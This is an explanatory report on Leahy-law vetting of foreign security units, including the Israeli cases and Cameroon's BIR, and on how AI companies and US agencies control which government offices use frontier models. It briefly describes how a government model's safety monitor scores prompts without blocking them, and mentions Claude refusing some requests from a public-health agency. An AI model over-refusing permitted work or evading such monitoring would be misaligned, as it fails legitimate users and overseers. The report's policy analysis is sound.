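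*Classified US Report Finds Backlog*, an October 2025 Washington Post article by Hudson, describes the steps. A working group that includes the American embassy in Jerusalem and the Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs must reach a consensus that a gross violation occurred. Both offices often advocate for Israel inside the American government. Officials consult the Israeli government about the incident and ask what it has done in response. If the group still concludes that the unit committed a gross violation, it can recommend a ban, which the Secretary of State must approve.

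Truthout's *State Department Office Finds “Hundreds” of Possible Israeli Rights Violations* adds that the process requires in-person meetings with high-level officials and can't proceed without a request to Israel for information. In theory, Israel could delay a case indefinitely by not answering. Israel has been slow to share information before. In its May 2024 assessment of Israel's written promises about its use of American weapons, the State Department noted that Israel had not supplied complete information for checking whether those weapons were used in alleged violations.

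| | Ordinary vetting | Israel's forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Embassy and bureau staff, occasionally an office director | A group of senior officials, then the Secretary of State |
| If officials disagree | The unit gets no aid | The unit stays eligible |
| Role of the foreign government | Officials need not consult it about an accusation | Officials must ask it about the incident and its response |
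| Time limit for a decision | None | None |

The second row matters most. One doubter is enough to stop aid in ordinary vetting, but in Israel's forum one doubter can stop a ban on aid. Josh Paul, a former State Department official and a critic of American policy in the Middle East, drew this contrast for Hudson.

The reversal is partly due to the type of aid. When equipment goes into a national stockpile, a forum for any country can only exclude units afterward. But the mandatory request to the foreign government and the higher rank of the officials apply only to Israel.

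State Department officials insist that they don't treat Israel differently. Blaha called this false in an article carried by Informed Comment (2025), a website about the Middle East. Blaha and Paul are not neutral, since both have helped lead a lawsuit over the issue. But the department's own inspector general also concluded that Israel's forum involves higher-ranking officials and takes longer than reviews for other countries, so there is little doubt that the process differs.

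It is harder to say whether the difference is unlawful. The statute bars aid once the Secretary of State has credible information that a unit committed a gross violation, but it doesn't specify how many meetings officials must hold to decide what is credible. Slowness alone doesn't make the procedure illegal, but the department breaks the law if it already has credible information about a unit and lets the aid continue while the meetings go on.

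### Five Israeli units

In April 2024 the State Department announced that five Israeli units had committed gross violations of human rights. All the incidents happened outside Gaza and before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. The department considered four of the units remediated, meaning it thought Israel had dealt with the offenders, and it was still discussing the fifth with the Israeli government.

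The fifth was Netzah Yehuda, a battalion set up for ultra-Orthodox soldiers. In January 2022 its soldiers stopped Omar Assad, a 78-year-old American, at a checkpoint in the West Bank. They bound and gagged him, and he died of a stress-induced heart attack. The Israeli military attributed his death to "moral failure and poor decision-making" by the soldiers. The State Department said at the time that it expected a thorough criminal investigation and full accountability.

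No soldier faced criminal penalties, but in August 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken decided that Netzah Yehuda had been remediated too and could keep receiving aid. The Biden administration said it was satisfied with Israel's response and noted that the soldiers involved had left the military. In Just Security's *The State Department’s Wrong Decision to Exempt IDF Unit*, Blaha objected that Israel had not punished or even charged anyone. He also rejected the idea that the case depended on Palestinian witnesses, since the military's own investigators had described what its soldiers did.

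The disagreement is about what counts as bringing offenders to justice. Under the department's guidance, "appropriate discipline" counts as well as prosecution, and removing a soldier from the army arguably qualifies. Blaha says that when he was director, the standard was prison. If he is right, Blinken applied a looser test to Netzah Yehuda than his department applied to other countries' units.

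The order of events was also unusual. Elsewhere, a barred unit loses its aid first and seldom regains it. The Israeli units never lost theirs, so Israel had less to gain by acting quickly.

DAWN, an advocacy group concerned with American policy in the Middle East, accused Blinken of delaying because sanctioning the units was not politically expedient. He did face pressure from both sides. In January 2024, Democrats in Congress were pressing President Biden to enforce human rights laws (Harris, 2024, *Pressure mounts on Biden to leverage human rights laws on Israel aid*), and in April Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu vowed to fight any American sanction on an Israeli unit. Blinken gave each side part of what it wanted by acknowledging the violations but keeping the aid.

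In December 2024, Palestinians sued the State Department in an American court for failing to apply the law to Israel. Tim Rieser, the adviser to Senator Leahy who led the drafting of the law, has also denounced the "Israel exception", according to a Just Security article about the suit. His view is good evidence of what the drafters intended, but a court would give more weight to the words Congress passed.

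### A backlog of more than 12 years

The State Department's inspector general had been looking into the forums since at least 2024. A September 2024 update from the office (State OIG, 2024) listed a review of Leahy vetting in selected countries, apparently the same inquiry. The office issued its report a year later as ISP-S-25-08, under the title *Classified Review of the Department of State's Implementation of Leahy Non-Traceable Assistance Requirements*. It acknowledged the report on its website but did not make it available there.

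In October 2025, two American officials told Hudson that, according to the report, Israeli units had committed "many hundreds" of potential violations in Gaza, which the State Department would need "multiple years" to review. The legal publication Lawfare obtained the report a year later. McBrien (2026), in *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers*, put the backlog of allegations against Israeli units at more than 12 years.

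A backlog measured in years is presumably the number of pending cases divided by the number officials review in a year. If "many hundreds" meant 600, a 12-year backlog would imply that the department was reviewing about 50 cases a year, or roughly one a week. More staff or fewer meetings would shorten the wait.

The backlog doesn't show how many Israeli units should lose aid, because officials have not yet judged the allegations in it. Some would be rejected under current practice, because vetting officials don't usually count civilian deaths in combat as gross violations. The best-known pending cases include the killing of seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024 and of more than 100 people around aid trucks near Gaza City that February. Allegations that soldiers tortured or executed prisoners would fit the usual interpretation of a gross violation much better.

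Officials also don't have to clear the whole queue to enforce the law, because one gross violation makes a unit ineligible. If 600 allegations concerned 60 units, officials could decide only the best-documented allegation against each unit and leave the rest until a government asked to have a unit's eligibility restored. At 50 cases a year, those 60 cases would take a little over a year. The department could have bigger reasons for delay than workload, since it had no such backlog when it considered the five units, whose violations predated the war.

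The senators who wrote to Rubio in November 2025 asked him to say by December 9 what staff the department needed and how it would change the procedure for Israel to match the one for other countries. Common Dreams reported that, days before Hudson's article appeared, the department had dismantled the website it opened in 2022 for outsiders to report abuses.

In November 2026, after the report became public, Blaha (2026) argued in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception"* that it shed more light on the department's failure to comply with the law. He had already told Hudson that he saw no difference between the Biden and Trump administrations on this issue, which counts against explaining the Israeli cases by the preferences of one president or party.

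### Armored vehicles for Cameroon

Cameroon's Rapid Intervention Battalion (BIR, from its French initials) is an elite army unit that American forces have trained. In 2017 Amnesty International accused it of war crimes in its campaign against Boko Haram insurgents, finding that its members beat and drowned detainees and tortured some to death. The first Trump administration cut some of the unit's aid in 2019. Cameroon denied the accusations of continuing abuse at the time.

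Raw Story's *‘Grotesque’ Trump deal arms foreign unit accused of torturing people to death* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of October 29, 2026 that the administration had agreed to send the BIR about $35 million in military aid, including armored personnel carriers. American officials and congressional aides told the newspaper that the State Department had negotiated the aid alongside a deal for Cameroon to accept non-Cameroonian deportees. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the top Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, had put a hold on the package, a customary way for a senator to delay military aid, but in April Rubio's staff told her that the administration was going ahead. She called the arrangement "grotesque".

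*Les États-Unis lient 35 millions $ d'aide militaire à l'accueil de migrants* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that Cameroon received 36 deportees between January and May, and that neither government had officially confirmed the deal. The United States also brought other inducements to the talks. Latin Times, citing documents reviewed by The New York Times, reported that the United States withheld $30 million from a United Nations refugee program in Cameroon and kept quiet about a deadly crackdown after the country's election. A Cameroonian official called this "blackmail". The United States released the $30 million two days before the first deportation flight landed.

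The State Department declined to discuss any agreement. It praised its cooperation with Cameroon on security and counterterrorism and said it follows the Leahy law.

That could be true in more than one way. Officials may have approved a part of the BIR that had no accusations against it, since department guidance sometimes allows them to approve a smaller unit within a barred one. They may have concluded that Cameroon was taking effective steps against the offenders, in which case the law requires a report to Congress. Or they may not consider the accusations credible, which would be hard to reconcile with the 2019 cut. If only part of the BIR passed, the vetting works only if the vehicles stay with that part, and a commander could quickly move them to another company.

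The administration has another reason for the aid besides deportations. American troops were preparing to return to Cameroon's Far North region as jihadist pressure grew around Lake Chad, according to Africa Intelligence's *US military prepares return to Far North* (2026), and Washington hoped to expand its intelligence gathering in the Sahel. American soldiers had already trained with the BIR for three weeks, in an exercise that Special Operations Command Africa's *U.S. Army and Cameroon Complete First Civil Affairs Joint Training Exchange* (2026) described as the first of its kind. Someone who took the jihadist threat seriously could want to equip the BIR even if Cameroon had accepted no deportees.

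Still, the Journal's sources described the aid and the deportation agreement as part of one negotiation. If the aid is part of the deal, the United States would lose the deportation agreement as well as a military partner if it found the BIR ineligible. The State Department was negotiating that agreement, and its staff also had to decide whether the unit could legally receive the aid.

In March 2026 Senator Tim Kaine tried a different law, introducing a resolution under Section 502B, the country-wide provision that presidents have largely ignored. According to Congress.wiki, the resolution would require the Secretary of State to send Congress a detailed statement on Cameroon's human rights practices within 30 days of the Senate adopting it.

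### Courts, wars and strategic need

One of the three main arguments for giving some partners special treatment is that allies with working courts should have the chance to deal with their own soldiers. This fits the law's purpose, because Leahy wanted foreign governments to prosecute offenders. It is therefore reasonable to ask Israel what it has done, and officials would do well to ask other countries too. But Israeli units keep their aid while the Americans wait for a reply.

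The argument also depends on whether the courts are working. Rubenstein (2025) warned in *The Crisis Of Accountability For Assaults On Palestinians*, an article for the lobbying group J Street, that events after the October 2025 ceasefire had made accountability in Israel even less likely. That autumn the country's top military lawyer resigned after admitting that she had approved leaking a video of alleged abuse at the Sde Teiman detention camp, and police arrested her. Prosecutors who face that much hostility at home may find it hard to bring abuse cases, but they did charge soldiers over Sde Teiman, so Israel's system was not wholly inactive.

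The second argument, for which there is good evidence, is that war produces more weapons transfers and accusations than officials can follow. Defense News reported that between October 2023 and April 2024, American officials couldn't track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions to Israel, many of them already in use. In May 2024 the State Department found it reasonable to conclude that Israel had used American weapons in violation of international law, but according to Fortune (2024), it said the war made it impossible for American officials to be certain.

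But the Leahy laws require only credible information, not certainty. Ukraine has also been fighting a large war with American weapons, and officials barred 11 of its units. And volume can't explain the Netzah Yehuda case, where officials were dealing with one death and a known unit, and had an account from the Israeli military.

The third argument is strategic need. Israel has received more American aid in total than any other country and gets at least $3.8 billion a year, and Washington wants its help against common enemies. Congress considered such needs when it wrote the laws, and it gave a waiver only to the Secretary of Defense. That waiver doesn't cover military grants to Israel, which come from an account the State Department manages. For those grants, strategic need is an argument for changing the law, which Congress could do openly.

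It is also a weak argument against barring one battalion. The United States could have barred Netzah Yehuda and kept arming the rest of the Israeli army, and Israel could still have equipped the battalion with weapons it bought itself. A ban would have done more diplomatic than military damage, because the United States would have officially found that an ally's soldiers had committed an atrocity and that the ally had not punished them.

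### How a relationship can weaken vetting

Officials who want to protect a partner can usually delay a decision instead of clearing a unit they believe is guilty. In Israel's case, they could ask for more information, hold another meeting or fail to agree, and the aid continued. Each step is easy to defend on its own. An outsider who sees only that no unit is on the list can't tell whether officials rejected the accusations or never finished reviewing them.

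The rank of the person who decides seems to matter as much as the value of the partner. Turkey is an important ally, but a vetting officer can reject a Turkish unit without a minister in either country hearing of it. A Secretary of State who decides a case also has to call the foreign government about hostages, bases or migrants, and may need its help that week. Israeli cases went to more senior officials, which may have looked like a sign of care, but those officials had the most to lose from a ban.

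The people who collect the evidence can also come under pressure. *US Embassy Aide Suppressed Report on Israeli Killings of Americans* (Zhang, 2026) described how David Milstein, an aide to the American ambassador to Israel, had gained enormous power over policy. If embassy staff expect a superior to bury damaging findings, the forum on which the embassy sits may never receive them. Most of the human rights bureau's offices closed in 2025, which removed some of the people who might have objected.

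A company that vets its own customers would have a similar conflict of interest. A ministry that buys an AI model for 50,000 employees is worth a lot of money to the seller, and the sales staff would know that long before anyone checked the record of the ministry's interrogation unit.

The 11 senators and Rubenstein want one procedure for every country. That would remove the special steps for Israel, but it would not settle what happens to non-traceable aid while officials are still deciding. Congress could require the department to put a unit on the barred list if an accusation remained unresolved after, say, six months. Delay would then hurt the partner, which would have to answer questions promptly to get its unit off the list.

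During a war, opponents of a partner could overwhelm the staff with hundreds of weak accusations and so cut off unit after unit. A single source filed most of the reports in the department's separate queue for civilian harm. Congress could reduce this risk by starting the six months only after a vetting officer judges an accusation credible on its face. But officials who wanted to protect the partner could then delay that judgment, unless someone outside the department checked how long it took.

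## Who decides today which government agencies may use powerful AI?

AI companies make most of these decisions themselves, through their terms of use, their contracts and the lists of countries they serve. The American government adds export controls and sanctions for foreign customers, and it increasingly dictates its own terms when it is the customer. Most of these controls depend on where a customer is or what it plans to do with the model. Hardly any depend on what a particular office has done in the past, which is the starting point for Leahy vetting.

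| Control | Who applies it | What it checks | Does it reach hosted access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policies and contracts | The AI company | The use | Yes |
| Verified-user programs | The AI company | The person or organization, and the stated purpose | Yes |
| Country and ownership rules | The AI company | The customer's country and its owners' country | Yes |
| Export licenses | The Commerce Department | The country, the organization and the use | Seldom |
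| Sanctions | The Treasury Department | Named people and organizations, occasionally a unit | Yes |
| Federal purchasing rules | The agency that buys | The AI company | Yes |

Officials don't apply the Leahy laws to sales, so those laws rarely come into it.

### What the companies' terms forbid

Anthropic's general usage policy prohibits customers from using its Claude models to design weapons, manage a battlefield or track people without their consent. The company relaxes these rules for selected government customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department, describes the terms that applied to the department's users in January 2026. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass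 surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. Its October 2025 policy prohibited national security and intelligence work unless the company had reviewed and approved it. In February 2026 it agreed to let the Defense Department use its models for all lawful purposes, with stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A few days later, OpenAI said that the agreement did not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and that they would need a separate one. Like unit vetting, this treats parts of one ministry differently, but OpenAI did not present it as a judgment on those agencies' records.

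In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. Its general policy for generative AI still prohibited monitoring people without their consent. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and since 2024 the company has barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

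The four companies forbid different uses, but all of them mainly ask what a model will be used for. An interrogation unit that tortures prisoners could therefore follow every term while using a model to translate its documents and summarize its case files. That work would be harmless in itself, but it would make the unit more efficient.

Checking only how a model is used can also block a legitimate customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to give the agency a suitable version. Anthropic could loosen the controls because it knew who the customer was, so vetting an office can also widen its access.

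Enforcement is harder still. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't directly see how the Defense Department uses the model, so it would probably learn of a violation only from a leak or the department itself.

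### Verified users of hacking tools

Under gated access, companies check customers more closely before giving them models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI began a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals prove their identity and organizations can apply for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and offered it to selected technology companies and organizations that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic also invited security professionals to apply for exemptions from safeguards that would otherwise block their work.

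A government agency can apply for access as an organization or negotiate directly. By August 2026, the government was discussing several sensitive uses of Mythos with Anthropic, according to the California court, while the two sides fought over whether Anthropic was a security risk.

These programs were designed to keep out criminals and foreign hackers, and an identity check suits that aim. It is a poor test of a security agency. A police hacking team that had broken into journalists' phones could still pass a check of identity and purpose, because its members are real police officers and investigating crime is a legitimate purpose. A reviewer would have to ask whose phones the team had broken into before.

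### Countries and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025, Anthropic also began refusing companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent could no longer open an account by giving its Singapore address.

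The ownership rule adds nothing for a police force, because the state owns it and the result depends only on whether the country is supported. Country lists are as blunt as the country-wide human rights law that Congress passed in 1974. Mexico and Bangladesh are on both companies' lists, so the special police of Tamaulipas and the Rapid Action Battalion were in supported countries, while a forensic laboratory in an unsupported country can't get an account whatever its record.

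### Export controls and sanctions

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most American export controls on commercial technology. A company that wants to send advanced AI chips to a restricted country must apply for a license, naming the customer and the intended use. Officials can refuse, attach conditions, or visit the customer after delivery. Exporters must also check customers against the Entity List, the department's list of foreign organizations that need a license for goods others could buy without one.

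Since 2020, the department has considered human rights in nearly all its licensing decisions for surveillance equipment. It later began requiring a license for sales of hacking tools to government customers in many countries. A reviewer could in principle ask which police office will use the tool, but the rules don't require anything like a Leahy check of that office's record.

U.S. export controls apply mainly to things that cross a border. With hosted access, the chips and the weights can stay in an American data center while a police officer abroad uses the model. The Commerce Department has long treated remote use of a computer as a service, which is generally not an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not for ordinary use of a model through a subscription. The Trump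 administration said in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

Two other kinds of rules sometimes cover hosted access. Americans need a license to support military intelligence agencies in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran, and supplying an AI service could count as support. Sanctions generally prohibit Americans from providing any service to the people and organizations on the Treasury's sanctions list.

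The US Treasury added Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion to its sanctions list in December 2021. As long as the battalion stays on the list, an American AI company can't lawfully sell it a subscription, even if Bangladesh pays with its own money. Of the rules now in force, these sanctions are the closest to a Leahy law for AI sales. But the Treasury decides case by case whom to list, and no statute requires it to act when it has credible information about torture. It also seldom lists police or army units in countries friendly to the United States.

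### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft has come closer than any other large AI supplier to refusing service to an individual security unit. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper had investigated with the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025) adds that an intelligence unit had allegedly used Azure to analyze the calls as well as store them.

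The Associated Press had reported in February on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products, and Microsoft employees had been protesting. A dozen of them were fired or arrested, according to The New Arab. In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it, with technical help from a consulting firm. Storing data from broad surveillance of civilians would have broken Microsoft's terms. But the company also promises customers not to look at their data, and opening the files, the obvious way to check for phone calls, would have broken that promise.

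Microsoft's reviewers read the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, without looking at customers' content, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). The records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including details of how much Azure storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

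A supplier can learn a good deal about stored audio from billing records. At ordinary phone quality, an hour of speech takes up about 29 megabytes, so a million hours would take up about 29 terabytes. The supplier might well notice an intelligence office that kept adding that much. Transcripts are much easier to miss, because an hour of conversation takes up perhaps 50 kilobytes as text, and a million hours would fit on a phone. If the office had a language model read the transcripts, the supplier would see heavy use of the model, but a large team of programmers can produce heavy use too. A review limited to business records would therefore be worse at detecting the kind of surveillance that frontier models make easier.

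On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the ministry. These included some cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Smith did not name the unit, and said the decision would not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region.

Microsoft closed the accounts the unit was using to break its terms, but unlike the State Department when it bars a unit, it did not announce that the unit was ineligible for everything else. It also did not have to decide whether anyone had been tortured or killed. Under the Leahy laws as officials apply them, surveillance alone would not have been enough to bar the unit.

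Microsoft also acted much faster than the State Department. It cut off access seven weeks after the Guardian's article, whereas the department's backlog of allegations against Israeli units would take more than 12 years to clear. Microsoft's decision was easier because it needed only enough evidence to enforce its own contract, and no foreign minister had to approve. It also had unusually good help from intelligence sources who talked to reporters, without whom it might not have looked at those subscriptions at all.

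Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, planned to move its surveillance data from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's, according to an extract from the newspaper's report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's request for comment. If the move went ahead, Microsoft ended its own involvement without stopping the surveillance. The Leahy laws have the same limit, since a barred battalion can still buy rifles from another country.

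### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic met much more resistance when it tried to restrict its own government's use of Claude. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

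Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not offer much protection, because existing law was not written to address the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company said it had never objected to particular military operations and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

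The department's position was that the government decides what the military does, within the law. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" terms into all the department's AI contracts. At a meeting on February 24, he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. The position has merit because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander doesn't want to discover during an operation that the supplier considers the operation a breach of contract.

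Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or get Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to provide what it needs. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

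The department then formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It challenged the one under section 3252 of title 10 in a federal court in San Francisco, together with the President's order and Hegseth's ban. It challenged the one under section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, in the federal appeals court in Washington, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief to that court. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that quotes the appeals court's opinion, reports that the department ordered its offices on March 6 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

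On August 27, 2026, the San Francisco judge ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had broken section 3252. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no back door into models the department had already installed, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of what the company had told the press.

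The judge also found that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. They had threatened to declare Anthropic's product essential days before calling the company a risk, and they kept negotiating a contract with it afterward. She did not order the department to buy Claude, since both sides agreed that the department could choose any supplier.

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the court's reasoning that the likely harm was financial and fell on one company, whereas a suspension would have had judges managing how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which held that the department had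 "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a national security risk. The court took its account of the department's reasons largely from a memorandum by one of the department's under secretaries.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different designations under different laws, but they are hard to reconcile on the facts. Anthropic can't access a copy of Claude on the department's own network, so it could not have disabled that copy during a battle. It does train the next version, so a department that depends on updates has some reason to care about its supplier's intentions. But that is true of every AI developer, and the department could have addressed the concern by buying from someone else. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer made much the same point to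 the appeals judges and added that the government usually reserves the label for companies from hostile countries.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives, and that he skipped the notice the law requires. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

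Anthropic's two restrictions applied to the whole department, so a unit with an appalling record could have used Claude for anything else the terms allowed. The outcome still matters for unit vetting, because a company that accepts "all lawful uses" across a ministry gives up the right to refuse one of its battalions, unless the contract preserves it. A company that insists on keeping that right knows from this case that it may face a similar outcome.

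The Defense Department did almost all the vetting in this relationship. It spent 18 months examining Anthropic before clearing the company for top secret work. Anthropic had no comparable process for vetting the offices that would use its model.

### The "any lawful purpose" clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, tried to write a similar demand into its own purchases. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft contract clause that would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) that the draft also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies, including its standard safety rules. The supplier would not have had to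 retrain the model.

This broke with custom. The government has traditionally bought commercial software on the seller's standard license, minus any terms that conflict with federal law, according to Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* (2026). The draft also left "lawful Government purpose" undefined.

After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a new draft on June 17 that dropped both provisions. The license now covered only the purposes set out in each contract, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA issued a final version around the end of September as a deviation from its regulations, which let it use the clause before holding the formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. GSA's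 retreat did not change the Defense Department's separate instruction to demand "any lawful use."

Parts of the final clause could still limit a supplier that wants to refuse an office. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. Whether a supplier's ban on mass surveillance would conflict with it probably depends on how the contract describes the work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the final version was a better balance but left "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor. He was discussing a requirement that models respond objectively, not surveillance.

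The rules on data could matter more. The clause has a category for "government usage context", which Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes as information that is generated by the government's use of the AI and that reveals how the government works or supports inferences about its nonpublic activities. A monthly bill showing that one office had suddenly begun processing thousands of hours of conversation would seem to fit. Earlier drafts prohibited suppliers from using government data to make business decisions. If the final clause protects usage records in the same way, a supplier might be unable to do with a US agency's account what Microsoft did with the Israeli ministry's.

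There is good reason for secrecy because a hostile government would want to know which American offices were using AI most heavily and for what. An exception for investigating breaches of contract, perhaps through an outside auditor with a security clearance, could protect that information and still let someone check whether the contract was being followed.

Outside the Defense Department, the government has kept buying from Anthropic. On October 27, a month after the appeals ruling, GSA expanded its agreement with the company. Federal agencies get 40 percent off the price of using Claude, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

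### American agencies at home

Under the Leahy laws, the United States has to stop aid to a police station in Guatemala if credible witnesses report that officers there tortured a prisoner. No American law sets a similar rule for domestic agencies, so a county jail isn't barred from buying a frontier model, or from using a federal grant to pay for it, solely because its officers tortured a prisoner.

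Victims can also sue, prosecutors can charge officers, and since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue a police force over a pattern of unconstitutional conduct. If the force loses, a court can order reforms, but the force can still buy AI unless the order forbids it. White House rules from 2025 require federal agencies to assess AI uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Like the companies' policies, these assessments cover the use rather than the agency, and the rules exempt national security systems.

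A government may not need a Leahy law for its own agencies if it is willing to act against them. The United States can't discipline a Guatemalan officer, so withholding aid is one of the few ways it can respond, but it can fire its own officers, cut their budget or close their office. The State Department's handling of Israeli units shows the risk of having officials judge a partner they depend on, and an administration may depend even more on its own immigration officers or domestic intelligence staff.

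For domestic agencies, a company's terms may be the main outside limit on which offices use its models. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over two such terms. Those terms protected Americans from surveillance, and the Leahy laws protect people abroad from forces that receive American aid. Neither protected foreigners whose messages an American military office read with the help of a model.

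## How would unit vetting for AI access work?

A security office would apply to use a model, someone would check the office's record, and the AI company would open accounts for the office only if it passed. No government or company runs such a scheme, but published proposals and existing policies contain many of its parts.

Most proposals for checking AI customers aim to stop misuse by private actors. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) urged the US government to make companies that rent out large amounts of computing power identify their customers, as banks must, and to let officials order them to refuse specific customers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that AI companies require a suitable credential for each category of risky content, such as a government certificate for work with dangerous germs.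 Identity checks for the milder categories would cost less than $2 per user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends closer checks on higher-risk customers and notes that banks sometimes review a customer's past transactions.

American export policy comes closer to the Leahy laws. The International Trade Administration (2023), a Commerce Department agency that helps American companies sell abroad, told Senator Ron Wyden that it would not promote a product if it saw a significant risk that a foreign government would use it to commit gross violations or to violate civil and political rights. One of its examples was facial recognition software for a government that had used similar technology against dissidents. According to Biometric Update's *US cedes markets for oppressive biometric surveillance goods to others*, the policy takes its "credible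 information" test from American aid law. A company that is refused loses only the government's help and may still make the sale.

The proposal closest to unit vetting is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which a former Google DeepMind employee wrote with Google in mind. It covers any customer with "government coercive authority over persons", meaning the power to watch, investigate, detain or use force, whatever the agency's name or country. That would include a civilian eavesdropping agency, which may fall outside the Leahy definition of a security force. The framework limits what these customers may do with a model. A unit-level scheme could use the framework's definition to decide whom to vet, then add a Leahy-style check of what the customer has already done.

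### Contract, office, account or product

A ministry often signs one contract for all its staff. Vetting only the contract would repeat the weakness of the American memos on equipment for the Gulf and Egypt, which cleared recipients as large as an interior ministry. Vetting only individual accounts would be too narrow, because a captain with a confirmed identity and a clean record may still work in an office that tortures people. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, also notes that under verified access, users may share or fake credentials, and that their intentions are harder to verify than their identities.

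The office is the most useful level to vet, and the Leahy definition of a unit covers a police hacking team as well as a battalion. The contract would list every office that may use the model, and the company would give each office its own group of named accounts. Adding an office would require a new check. The Google framework similarly requires an agency to notify the company before sharing access with a government body that the contract doesn't name.

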